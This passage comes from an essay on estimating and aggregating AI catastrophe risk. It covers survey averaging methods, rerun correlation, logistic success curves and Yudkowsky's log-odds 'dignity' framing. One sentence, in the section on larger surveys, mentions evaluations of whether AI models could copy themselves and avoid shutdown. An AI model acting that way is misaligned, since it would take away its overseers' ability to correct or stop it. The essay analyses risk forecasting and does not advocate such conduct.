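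Many results are low because one low answer lowers the product more than one high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

The same survey produced very different headline figures, depending on how Bates combined the answers.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step using odds, then multiply the six averages | 18.7% |
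| Simple average of the 5,000 simulated risks | 9.65% |
| Average of the 5,000 simulated risks using odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take a simple average | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average using odds | 2.3% |

"Using odds" here means taking the geometric mean of odds. To average two probabilities this way, one converts them to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts back. The result depends heavily on answers near 0% or 100%. The simple average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91%. This is why 18.7% is so much higher than 9.65%. When a commenter asked Bates to use simple averages for the six steps instead, their product was 9.74%, almost the same as the average of the simulations.

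The 1.6% is low for the same reason. Most of the simulated risks are small, and some are tiny. For example, risks of 0.1% and 19.1% have a simple average of 9.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a risk of 1.5%.

If the simulations describe the worlds we might be in, the simple average is the right p(doom). The reader who gave the election example noticed that Bates's results put a 7.6% chance on the risk being above 35%. That alone makes the overall risk at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so it can't be 1.6%. Rheingans-Yoo's button leads to the same conclusion. The geometric mean would put the chance of winning at about 9% rather than 25%, and anyone who used it would turn down a bet worth $5 on average.

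Bates thought there was a case for either average, but said his main point was about the distribution. Someone could accept 9.65% as the overall risk and still believe that it comes mostly from a minority of very dangerous worlds.

### Disagreement is not the same as chance

The distribution's spread depends only on how much the respondents disagree with one another, which is a worse problem than the choice of average. Each respondent gave a single number for each step, so the coin-flip respondent and the two-worlds respondent would both have written 50%. The reader who invented the pair pointed out that Bates's method would therefore give the same results whether everyone surveyed was like the first or everyone was like the second.

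One of Bates's checks illustrates this. To test whether his method created a spread out of nothing, he made 20 copies of Carlsmith's estimate for each step, each within 1% of the original, and ran the simulation on them. The spread almost disappeared, so the method passed. But the simulation would have shown almost no spread even if Carlsmith had been very unsure whether he was in a dangerous world or a safe one.

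The method also gets some individual answers wrong. Suppose a respondent gives 50% for whether alignment is hard and 100% for every other step. Her answers multiply to 50%, and Bates would count that as a world where the risk is 50%. But the difficulty of alignment is the same in every rerun, so on her view the risk is either 0% or 100%. Bates's reading would be right if her 50% were instead for whether AI agents would start seeking power, and she thought accidents would decide that.

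Some respondents told Bates that they couldn't answer accurately with one number because their beliefs had, for example, two separate peaks. He had chosen not to ask for distributions because he planned to generate them from the differences between respondents.

Those differences are still some evidence, because if well-informed people's answers on the difficulty of alignment range from 5% to 95%, an outsider should probably be unsure about it too. But if 42 people all gave even odds to alignment being easy or hard, their answers would not differ, even though each thought the outcome might be nearly fixed.

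This affects Bates's advice that grant-makers spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That research would be very valuable if his respondents were mostly unsure about facts it could uncover, and much less valuable if they thought the outcome depended on accidents that hadn't happened yet, but we can't tell from the survey which was the case.

### Six steps and a few low answers

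Bates's result also depends on modeling catastrophe as the outcome that requires six things to happen. One commenter thought that many people would give answers too close to 50%, because anything else felt overconfident, or would forget to assume that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplied across six steps, those mistakes would make the risk look very small. The commenter expected a model like Soares's, in which survival requires many things to go right, to give a much higher risk and be just as misleading.

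If people gave the same answers for six steps that were all necessary for survival, the average chance of survival in the same simulations would be 9.65%, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 90%.

Another commenter doubted that all of Carlsmith's steps were necessary. The commenter argued that even without strong incentives, somebody would probably build powerful AI agents out of scientific curiosity, and that even if aligned agents were easy to build, somebody would probably try a different design to see what happened.

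Bates replied that he had searched for models with probabilities attached and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into it. He thought people who saw many routes to catastrophe should publish their own model. He had also merged steps that might be redundant, leaving four. This made extremely low risks rarer, but risks below 3% were still common. In a later essay, he changed the model's structure to allow for researchers solving alignment before a catastrophe could happen, and the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

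Another reader worried about a few very low answers. In the simulations, a person who gives extreme answers for three steps can affect about three times as many results as a person who does so for one. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the 1.6% figure rose to about 7%. Very low risks became much less common, although he thought the general pattern survived. He wasn't sure dropping those answers was reasonable. Without them, people disagreed by a factor of ten or more on only one step, whether humanity could contain a misaligned AI. Bates doubted anyone knew the other steps that precisely.

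### What larger surveys asked

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended these experts, so they weren't a random sample.

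The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They then spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain much either. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

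The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

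They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The goals that training tends to produce and the difficulty of killing everyone are probably much the same in every rerun, while society's response could vary more. So much of the disagreement seems to be about fixed facts, but we can't infer from this what any one participant expected from reruns.

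The cruxes provide a little information about this. For at least half of each group, one question would be at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. If we measure information by how much of the variance p(1 − p) it removes, those participants must have a rerun correlation of at least 0.05 to 0.1 for reruns that start in 2030, when the answer to the question will be known. This rules out the view that every possible world in 2030 has the same chance of catastrophe, but not much else. It also doesn't show that the answer to the question is fixed today, because accidents between now and 2030 might change it.

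Other surveys have asked for single probabilities too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and is described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In 2026, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and the probability of AI directly causing one. These questions define the event much more clearly than "doom" does, but the coin-flip respondent and the two-worlds respondent could still give identical answers to both.

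*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts which arguments and scenarios convinced them, and found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. This again seems to be a disagreement about fixed facts, though people who disagree about facts can still agree that luck will matter a great deal.

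Survey organizers can misstate what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel behind the 2026 survey. Readers later found an error in how the institute had presented one question about AI progress, and the institute revised its report. The question asked for a "metaprediction", a forecast of what other people would later judge to have happened, not the probability that it would happen. A survey about reruns will need very careful wording, since even experienced forecasters can confuse the two.

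### People treat knowable and random events differently

Before ordering the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama didn't know whether bin Laden was there or whether the raid would succeed. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) use the raid to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Whether bin Laden was there was a fact that somebody could have known, while the raid's success depended largely on chance and partly on knowable facts. If the raid were rerun many times from the moment the helicopters took off, bin Laden would be in the compound every time or never, but the raid might succeed in some reruns and fail in others.

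*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, by Ülkümen and colleagues, argues that people make this distinction intuitively, and it shows in ordinary speech. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy*, discussed below, cites their work showing that people tend to say they are "pretty sure" Sacramento is the capital of California, but that there is a "good chance" they will win a hand of blackjack. The questions "How sure are you that AI will cause a catastrophe?" and "What is the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe?" might therefore lead people to think about different things.

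Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested whether the distinction affects the probabilities people give. They first asked 75 basketball fans about games between the Chicago Bulls and the Detroit Pistons. Some fans read that the teams would play on 21 March, and on average gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning. Others read that the teams would play on three dates, including 21 March, and on average gave the Bulls a 63% chance of winning the 21 March game. Reminders of similar games seem to have made fans think more about luck.

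150 college basketball fans estimated the chances in 28 tournament games and rated how knowable or random the results were. For each extra point towards "knowable" on a seven-point scale, their estimates were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In the quarter of ratings closest to "knowable", 16% of the estimates were exactly 0% or 100%, compared with none in the quarter closest to "random".

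The researchers found the same pattern across 12 subjects, from the sizes of oceans to football matches. People may simply know more about some subjects than others, so the researchers also asked how strong the evidence was on each side, such as how good each team was. They then estimated a number k in the equation

odds = (strength of evidence for ÷ strength of evidence against)ᵏ

A larger k means a person turns the same evidence into a more extreme probability. The value of k was about four times as large for the subject people rated most knowable as for the one they rated least knowable.

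Some of this is sensible. In a third study, people were more confident about which of two cities had been warmer on average over a year than about which had been warmer on a randomly chosen day. They were right to be, because the city that is warmer on average can still be the colder one on many days.

A fourth study tested whether an irrelevant task could have the same effect. One hundred students predicted whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. Half were told to find a pattern, and half were told the order was random. They then estimated how likely one city was to be hotter than another on a future date. The pattern-seekers' estimates were on average 2.9 percentage points further from 50%, and k was 1.44 for them and 0.97 for the others. The game had nothing to do with the weather, so this looks like a bias. However, the pattern-seekers didn't reliably rate the weather as more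 knowable, which makes it less clear why their estimates differed.

People who saw events as more knowable weren't more or less accurate overall. They were better at distinguishing likely from unlikely events, but also more overconfident, and the overconfidence tended to hurt their accuracy more on difficult questions.

Nobody in these studies estimated the risk of AI catastrophe. If the findings carry over, people who think the outcome is already settled may state a more extreme p(doom) than people who think it is open, even when they read the evidence the same way. Suppose two people both think the evidence for doom is twice as strong as the evidence against it. With the students' values of k, the person who thinks the outcome is settled would put p(doom) at 73%, and the person who thinks it is open would put it at 66%. If they thought the evidence was evenly balanced, both would say 50%.

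A more extreme estimate can be reasonable. Someone with strong evidence that alignment is hard, who also thinks accidents can't save humanity, should have a higher p(doom) than someone with the same evidence who thinks they often could. An outcome can also be nearly fixed without being knowable. Someone who thinks the difficulty of alignment has already settled the outcome, but that nobody can discover it in time, might well rate the outcome as unpredictable.

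### Two questions a survey could add

A survey could find out which view people hold by asking them about reruns of history. As a precedent, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that analysts must address and communicate uncertainty from both lack of knowledge and randomness.

The answers would be hard to interpret if surveys took the simpler approach of asking people how much of their uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a machine-learning system that has ruled out every chance for an event except 0 and 1, but can't determine which is correct. This is either the greatest possible lack of knowledge or the least, depending on the definition. The two-worlds respondent is in almost the same position.

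The survey should first define the catastrophe, give a date and ask for p(doom). It should mention reruns only after that, because the basketball experiment suggests that thinking about repeated events can pull estimates towards 50%. It should then explain that each rerun starts on, say, 1 January 2027, with the same people, institutions, technology and difficulty of alignment, but with different small accidents. Two more questions would follow:

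- **Repeat question:** Suppose you learned that one rerun had ended in catastrophe. What probability would you give to a second rerun ending in catastrophe?
- **Share question:** Imagine a very large number of reruns. How likely do you think it is that under 10% of them end in catastrophe? That 10% to 90% do? That over 90% do?

If p is a forecaster's p(doom) and q is her answer to the repeat question, her rerun correlation is (q − p)/(1 − p). The table shows how four forecasters, each with a p(doom) of 50%, would answer.

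| Belief about the share of reruns ending in catastrophe | Repeat question | Share question: under 10% / 10–90% / over 90% | Rerun correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 50% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0 |
| 1% or 99%, equally likely | 98% | 50% / 0% / 50% | 0.96 |
| 21% or 79%, equally likely | 67% | 0% / 100% / 0% | about 0.33 |
| Two-thirds credence in 50%, one-sixth in almost 0%, one-sixth in almost 100% | 67% | 17% / 67% / 17% | about 0.33 |

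Both questions are needed to tell these forecasters apart. The forecaster who thinks the chance is either 21% or 79% answers the share question the same way as the coin-flip respondent in the top row, but answers the repeat question differently. She answers the repeat question the same way as the forecaster in the bottom row, but only the bottom-row forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome is nearly fixed.

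The answers would also reveal some misunderstandings. A respondent's answer to the repeat question should never be lower than their p(doom), because one catastrophe can't be evidence that another is less likely. Someone who answers the share question with 50%, 0% and 50% must have a p(doom) between 45% and 55%. Asking both questions again about reruns that start in 2030 would show whether people expect the outcome to become more fixed by then.

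The questions would also be useful for people with a low p(doom). A sceptic at 0.12% might think catastrophe would take a freak accident, so her answer to the repeat question would also be about 0.12%. Or she might think catastrophe could happen only if she is badly wrong about how AI works. Her answer would then be close to 100%, because a single catastrophe would convince her that she was wrong.

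## What counting safety work in log odds assumes

Rounded percentages can hide large relative changes in very small chances. A project that raises the chance of success from one in a million to five in a million improves the odds fivefold, but both figures round to 0.0%. Yudkowsky made this point in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security.

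In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its boss plans to leave security until a prototype works. Amber hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, on which progress multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds against this company at 1,000,000 to 1, and thinks good advice might bring them down to 200,000 to 1. If the company had a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to try to raise that to 30% or 80%.

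The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Coral's advice would add about 2.3 bits and raise the chance of success by 0.0004 percentage points. Raising the chance by 15 points, from 15% to 30%, takes only 1.3 bits. Plotted against log odds, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

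On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring work on AI risk by how much it adds to humanity's log odds of survival. He thought humanity would almost certainly die, and that people would struggle to stay motivated by changes too small to show up as percentages. He called the quantity "dignity". A project that doubled humanity's chance of survival from "0% to 0%" would earn one bit. (Doubling a tiny chance is almost the same as doubling the odds. At 50%, doubling the odds gives 66.7%.)

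The post appeared on April Fool's Day, so readers wondered how much of it was a joke. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and the final answer were jokes. The title announced the idea as MIRI's new strategy, and the final answer pretended that the whole post was an April Fool's joke. The "0%" loosely meant a very small chance. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, had heard Yudkowsky say much the same at other times of year.

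How much one bit raises the chance of survival depends heavily on the starting estimate of risk. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. One bit would raise the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points on the lowest of these estimates and by about 2 points on the highest.

Yudkowsky placed what hope he had in being wrong. If he had misunderstood AI in some way that made the problem easier, humanity might survive, provided people had done enough good work beforehand to take advantage of it. He called this a "miracle", by which he meant that reality had turned out better than his model, not that an improbable accident had happened. But if his model is wrong, it is wrong in every rerun. His small credence in survival is therefore largely doubt about a fixed fact. (He also warned that surprises usually make things harder. If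 you have misunderstood rocketry, your rocket probably explodes early. It doesn't fly perfectly on half the fuel.)

### Two ways to derive the curve

The logistic curve follows from the threshold model, in which humanity survives exactly when its effort E is at least the difficulty D, if we make one more assumption. Suppose D is the same in every rerun but nobody knows it, and a person's credence about ln D follows a logistic distribution. This is a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Call the median difficulty m and the width of the distribution s. Then

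chance of survival = P(ln D ≤ ln E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln E − ln m)/s))

and therefore

log odds of survival = (ln E − ln m) / s

The log odds rise linearly with the logarithm of effort. If s is 1, the odds are E/m, so each doubling of effort adds one bit. With a median difficulty of 400 units, efforts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 units give survival chances of 20%, 33%, 50% and 67%.

Now suppose that everybody knows the difficulty is exactly m, but luck varies between reruns. In each rerun, luck multiplies humanity's effort by a new factor L, and ln L follows a logistic distribution with a median of 0 and a width of s. Humanity survives when E × L is at least m. Because the distribution is symmetrical,

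chance of survival = P(ln L ≥ ln m − ln E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln E − ln m)/s))

which is the same formula. With 100 units of effort and a difficulty of 400, the chance of survival is again 20%.

When difficulty is unknown and there is no luck, every rerun of a given world ends the same way, so the rerun correlation ρ is 1. When difficulty is known and luck varies, 20% of reruns end in survival and ρ is 0. Someone who says humanity is low on the logistic success curve could believe either, or any mixture of the two.

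The second derivation looks less realistic when s is 1, because it needs so much luck. Accidents would have to multiply the effect of humanity's effort by four or more in a fifth of reruns, and divide it by four or more in another fifth. It is much easier to believe that we don't know the difficulty of alignment to within a factor of four.

Cotton-Barratt's model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* is close to the first derivation. He acknowledged that it left out luck, but didn't expect including it to change the results much. He was interested in problems so unfamiliar that we shouldn't put more than 30% credence on any tenfold range of difficulty, such as 100 to 1,000 units. For a logistic distribution, this means s must be at least about 1.9. Doubling effort then adds at most about half a bit, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about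 59%.

### The curve far below 50%

The straight line is least certain at very low odds, which is where Yudkowsky wanted to use it. Cotton-Barratt suggested a simpler approximation in which each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points, rather than bits. If the difficulty lies between 1 and 10,000 units, each doubling within that range adds about 7.5 points, and doublings below 1 unit add nothing.

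A normal distribution would give a different answer again. Suppose each doubling of effort moves humanity half a standard deviation along a normal curve. A doubling then adds about 1.2 bits if the chance starts at 50%, but 3.4 bits if it starts at one in a million, where the chance rises about tenfold. Nobody has enough evidence about AI to choose between these distributions so far from the middle.

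According to Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, people use log odds mostly for mathematical convenience, which doesn't make them realistic. He wanted a scale on which we should be willing to pay the same for every step, and wasn't sure that one exists. Halving a risk of extinction from 50% to 25% adds 1.6 bits to the log odds of survival, and halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds 1.0. If the risk comes from a single event, halving the 50% risk is worth 50 times as much as halving the 1% risk. But if the risks are yearly and constant, halving the 50% risk adds two years to humanity's expected future, and halving the 1% risk adds a hundred. So equal numbers of bits don't have equal value, and we can't say which reduction is worth more without knowing whether the probability refers to a single event or to each year.

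Sometimes we can tell that the next doubling will achieve very little. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. The article itself adds that the next doubling may be worth far less than usual when nobody has a plan of attack. MIRI has described alignment as a problem of this kind, so the people most attracted to counting bits have a particular reason to doubt that each doubling of effort will add the same number of bits.

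Log odds have a better justification when survival requires several independent things to go right. If it requires three, each with a 10% chance, the chance of survival is 0.1%. Doubling any one of those chances doubles the chance of survival, which adds about one bit. If three groups each double a different one, together they add about three bits. Howes derived the same approximation for disasters that must pass through several stages. The approximation works while the overall chance is small, but it fails if all three conditions depend on one unknown fact.

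### One bit inside each world

So far a bit has meant a doubling of the overall odds. But someone might instead claim that a project doubles the odds inside each possible world, meaning among the reruns that share that world's fixed facts. The two claims are equivalent for the coin-flip respondent, because every world he considers has the same 50% chance. One bit raises that chance to 66.7% in either case.

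For the two-worlds respondent, adding one bit in each world raises a 1% chance of survival to 1.98% and a 99% chance to 99.50%. Her average rises from 50% to only 50.7%. To raise it to 66.7%, the project would have to add about 5.6 bits in each world.

| Survival chance in each possible world | Average after adding one bit in every world | Gain in overall log odds | 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 66.7% | 1 bit | 1 |
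| 27% or 73%, equally likely | 63.5% | 0.80 bits | 0.79 |
| 1% or 99%, equally likely | 50.7% | 0.043 bits | 0.040 |

The last two columns nearly match, and for very small gains they match exactly. Suppose some work adds a small amount δ to the log odds of survival in every world. In a world where the chance of catastrophe is θ, the chance of survival rises by θ(1 − θ)δ, so the average rise is E[θ(1 − θ)]δ. Dividing by p(1 − p) converts this into a change in the overall log odds:

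change in overall log odds = δ × E[θ(1 − θ)] / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − ρ)δ

The last step follows because E[θ(1 − θ)] is the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance, and 1 − ρ is that part's share of the total.

Medical statisticians call this shrinkage non-collapsibility. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Campbell and Jansen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a treatment for lung disease that multiplies the odds of disease by 0.61 both for smokers, who have a 50% risk, and for non-smokers, who have a 12% risk. In a trial that enrols equal numbers of both, the change in the overall log odds is only 85% as large as the change within each group. The formula gives a similar answer, since 1 − ρ is 0.83 before treatment and 0.87 after it.

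The effect shrinks more when the groups' untreated risks are further apart, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows with two equally common groups. When those risks are 18% and 62%, the effect on log odds for the combined population is about 79% of the effect within each group. In both examples, treatment changes everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the shrinkage comes entirely from averaging probabilities across groups with different untreated risks.

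*Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* (Thompson, Kahan and Copas, 2026) describes a closer parallel. Some trials assign whole hospitals to a treatment, and patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. The more similar their results, the more the treatment's effect on the odds within each hospital differs from its effect on the odds for all patients together. The hospitals correspond to possible worlds and the patients to reruns.

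Thompson and colleagues suggest that a hospital manager may care more about the effect within hospitals, while a policy maker may care more about the effect across the whole population. Humanity is like the manager because it has only one world, as she has only one hospital. But we don't know which world we are in, so to decide what to do now we need the average effect across the worlds we might be in.

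### When effort moves the threshold

A commenter on Bates's essay argued that if alignment is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 99% risk, extra work probably achieves little either way, at least if success is logistic in effort. This holds if the work adds about one bit of log odds in each world. For example, more careful checking might halve the 1% risk of an accident in the easy world and double the 1% chance of a lucky escape in the hard one.

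The conclusion doesn't follow if the work adds effort towards a threshold. In the first derivation, doubling the effort from 100 to 200 units raises the chance of survival from 20% to 33%, a gain of one bit. The formula would put the gain at zero, because ρ is 1 and 1 − ρ is zero, but it doesn't apply here. It assumes that the work adds a small, equal amount to the log odds in every world, whereas the extra effort changes the outcome completely where the difficulty is between 100 and 200 and adds nothing anywhere else.

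The two calculations agree if outcomes depend slightly on luck. Suppose accidents change the effect of humanity's effort by about 7%, which corresponds to a width of 0.04. In a world of known difficulty, the log odds then rise at 25 bits per doubling of effort. Suppose also that our uncertainty about the difficulty gives the overall curve a width of 1. The overall log odds then rise at one bit per doubling, and ρ is 0.96. Multiplying 25 by 1 − ρ also gives 1, so the factor still applies, but the large number of bits that extra effort adds in each world offsets it.

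So a high rerun correlation is a reason to doubt a project that slightly improves humanity's luck in every scenario, but not to doubt research that could make an otherwise unworkable alignment method work.

Bits of this kind can't always be added together, though. For the person who gave 45%, 10% and 45% credence to difficulties of 40, 110 and 400, raising effort from 100 to 120 units increased survival from 45% to 55%, or by 0.58 bits. Another 20 units would add nothing, so two projects that would each contribute 0.58 bits on their own could contribute only 0.58 bits together. A running total of bits makes sense only if the person's credence about the difficulty is spread smoothly enough to approximate the logistic curve.

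### Averaging log odds

A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a different problem. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. Another gives an even chance of ending up with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, which averages to 0.55%. The second plan is better if we want humanity to survive. But the average of its two log odds corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so anyone who maximises average log odds will choose the first. (This is the geometric mean of odds that gave Bates his 1.6%.)

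The choice also depends on when we average. Before the lottery, its overall chance of 0.55% has higher log odds than 0.5%. If we instead average the log odds after each possible result, the lottery looks worse. The reader pointed out that this breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual consistency conditions for choosing between gambles.

Counting in log odds can also make learning look harmful. If someone has a 0.55% chance of survival and then finds out whether it is really 0.1% or 1%, her log odds fall by about 0.8 bits on average. Her chance of survival is no lower, and it might rise if she can use what she has learned. Above 50%, counting in log odds can make learning look helpful when it isn't. If she has a 90% chance and finds out whether it is really 81% or 99%, her log odds rise by about 1.2 bits on average, even if she can do nothing with the answer.

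The reader also asked whether uncertainty about logical facts should count in the same way as uncertainty about quantum events. Someone who averages probabilities across quantum branches but log odds across possible worlds would accept the lottery between 0.1% and 1% if a quantum coin decided it, but refuse it if the result depended on an unknown fact about the mathematics of alignment. Someone who maximises the log odds of her overall credence avoids these problems. Log odds rise whenever probability does, so she will always choose the plan with the highest chance of survival.

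Yudkowsky replied that log odds make sense as a short-term goal, for the same reason that gamblers bet only a fraction of their bankroll. A gambler who expects more good bets later shouldn't take one with a 51% chance of doubling all her money and a 49% chance of losing it. To treat survival this way, he said, we must expect more chances to multiply the odds and not expect chances to add a fixed amount of probability, and the opportunities must continue until the returns start to diminish.

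His reply works well when those conditions hold. Suppose humanity would have a 0.1% chance of survival with no further work. A risky plan has a 51% chance of doubling the odds and a 49% chance of making survival impossible. If this is the last opportunity, the plan is slightly better than doing nothing, because it raises the chance of survival to 0.102%. But if ten more projects will each double the odds, humanity has a 51% chance of survival without the risky plan and only 34% with it.

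The same ten projects can even reverse the ranking in the reader's example. They would raise the flat 0.5% chance to 84%, and the lottery's two possible chances from 0.1% to 51% and from 1% to 91%, for an average of 71%. The flat chance ends up better, which matches the ranking by average log odds, even though it started out lower than the lottery's average. With fewer than about five doublings to come, the lottery is better.

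The reader objected that anyone who expects the odds to keep doubling should already think survival is likely. That is correct, and the 0.1% in the example has to mean the chance of survival if nobody does any more work. Yudkowsky was offering a way to value each step for people who did not expect enough steps to make survival likely. The reader accepted that it could be a useful rule of thumb, and compared it to rewarding a game-playing program for each level it clears when the aim is to finish the game.

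But the bankroll argument can't show that learning whether our chance is 0.1% or 1% would be harmful. The same ten projects give an average of 71% whether or not we find out, and finding out might help us choose better ones.

### Finding out which world we are in

Bates used his example of Smith, the bad electrician, to show why someone might pay to learn. With a 10% risk of fire each year, the owner might buy a fire blanket and expensive insurance. Once she hears about Smith, neither looks right. If her risk is 1%, she can do almost nothing and save the premium. If it is 50%, she should sell the house or replace the wiring at once. Before doing either, she should find out who did the wiring, which meant nothing to her before she heard about Smith.

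She should also react differently to a fire in the two cases. If every house has a 10% risk, a fire this year is bad luck and next year's risk is still 10%. If the risk depends on whether Smith did the wiring, a fire makes it about 92% likely that he did hers, and next year's risk rises to 46%.

We can calculate how much she should pay to learn who wired the house. Suppose a fire would cost her $200,000, and $30,000 of new wiring would cut any house's risk to 1%. Over the next year alone, doing nothing has an expected cost of $20,000, and rewiring costs $32,000 including the remaining risk, so without more information she should do nothing. If she can find out first, she will rewire only a house that Smith wired. Her expected cost then falls to about $7,500, so the information is worth about $12,500. If every house had a 10% risk, finding out who wired hers would be worth nothing.

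Suppose a grant-maker can fund alignment research or a campaign for a treaty. If alignment is fairly easy, the research would raise humanity's chance of survival by 6 percentage points and the campaign would raise it by 1. If alignment is very hard, the research would achieve nothing and the campaign would add 4 points. A grant-maker who thinks these two cases are equally likely should fund the research, for an average gain of 3 points. She would gain 5 points on average if she could find out first which case is true. If the gains are proportional to the money spent on the project, she should be willing to spend up to 40% of her budget on finding out.

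Even if she is unsure about the difficulty, learning it is valuable only if the answer could change her decision and arrives in time to use. If the treaty campaign were the better choice in both worlds, she would choose it either way. Bates's model described only how the risk was spread, and he said that deciding what to do about AI risk would take a different model.

### Playing to your outs

A person who can't find out which world she is in still has to decide which possible worlds to focus her work on. Soares focuses on the worlds where his choices could affect survival. Measuring safety work in probability supports that focus, but averaging log odds does not.

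Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a bleak world where humanity has a 1-in-100,000 chance of survival, and 10% to a hopeful world where it has a 40% chance. One project would add one bit of log odds only in the bleak world, and another would add half a bit only in the hopeful world. The first adds 0.9 bits on average and the second adds 0.05, so the first is 18 times better by average log odds. But the first raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.0009 percentage points, while the second raises it by 0.85 points, about 950 times as much.

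Yudkowsky made a similar choice about his own effort. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because the curve is steeper there. Someone who valued every bit of log odds equally would have had no reason to work harder at that point.

Yet he strongly opposed people choosing a hopeful assumption and acting as if it were true. He thought they would rarely stop at one. Whenever they met another discouraging fact, they would reason that humanity was doomed if the fact was true, so they might as well assume it was false. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.24% chance of being real. He also thought plans in this field work far less often than they seem likely to. He estimated that a plan that looked certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one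 that looked 40% likely to work had essentially no chance.

Such plans can also do damage when the assumption is false. Suppose a plan would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in a world we consider 5% likely, and reduce it by 1 point otherwise. On average, the plan lowers the chance of survival by 0.45 points. Its supporters will miss this if they consider only the world where it works.

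Ladish accepted all of these warnings but found the talk of dying depressing. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game, called her "outs", and play so that she wins if she draws one, rather than try to limit her losses. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. He didn't know of any outs for AI, so he said playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

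He distinguished betting on a comfortable assumption from working on something that any successful plan would need. Someone might think it unlikely that governments will slow AI development and that researchers will then solve alignment in the extra time. She can still work on alignment, knowing that her work will help only if governments act, without overestimating the chance that they will.

Several commenters thought the card game was a dangerous comparison, because a Magic player knows what is in her deck. People working on AI may be wrong that something is an out, and they may know of only a small share of the outs that exist. A drastic plan to buy time might look sensible to somebody who thinks it is the only hope, but ruin other people's chances. One commenter compared the situation to a program with unknown bugs, where the best anyone can do is tidy up the code. Another pointed out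 that any win in a game is better than any loss, but in life it matters how good an out is. Great sacrifices might be worth making to improve humanity's chances by 2 points, but not by 0.02 points.

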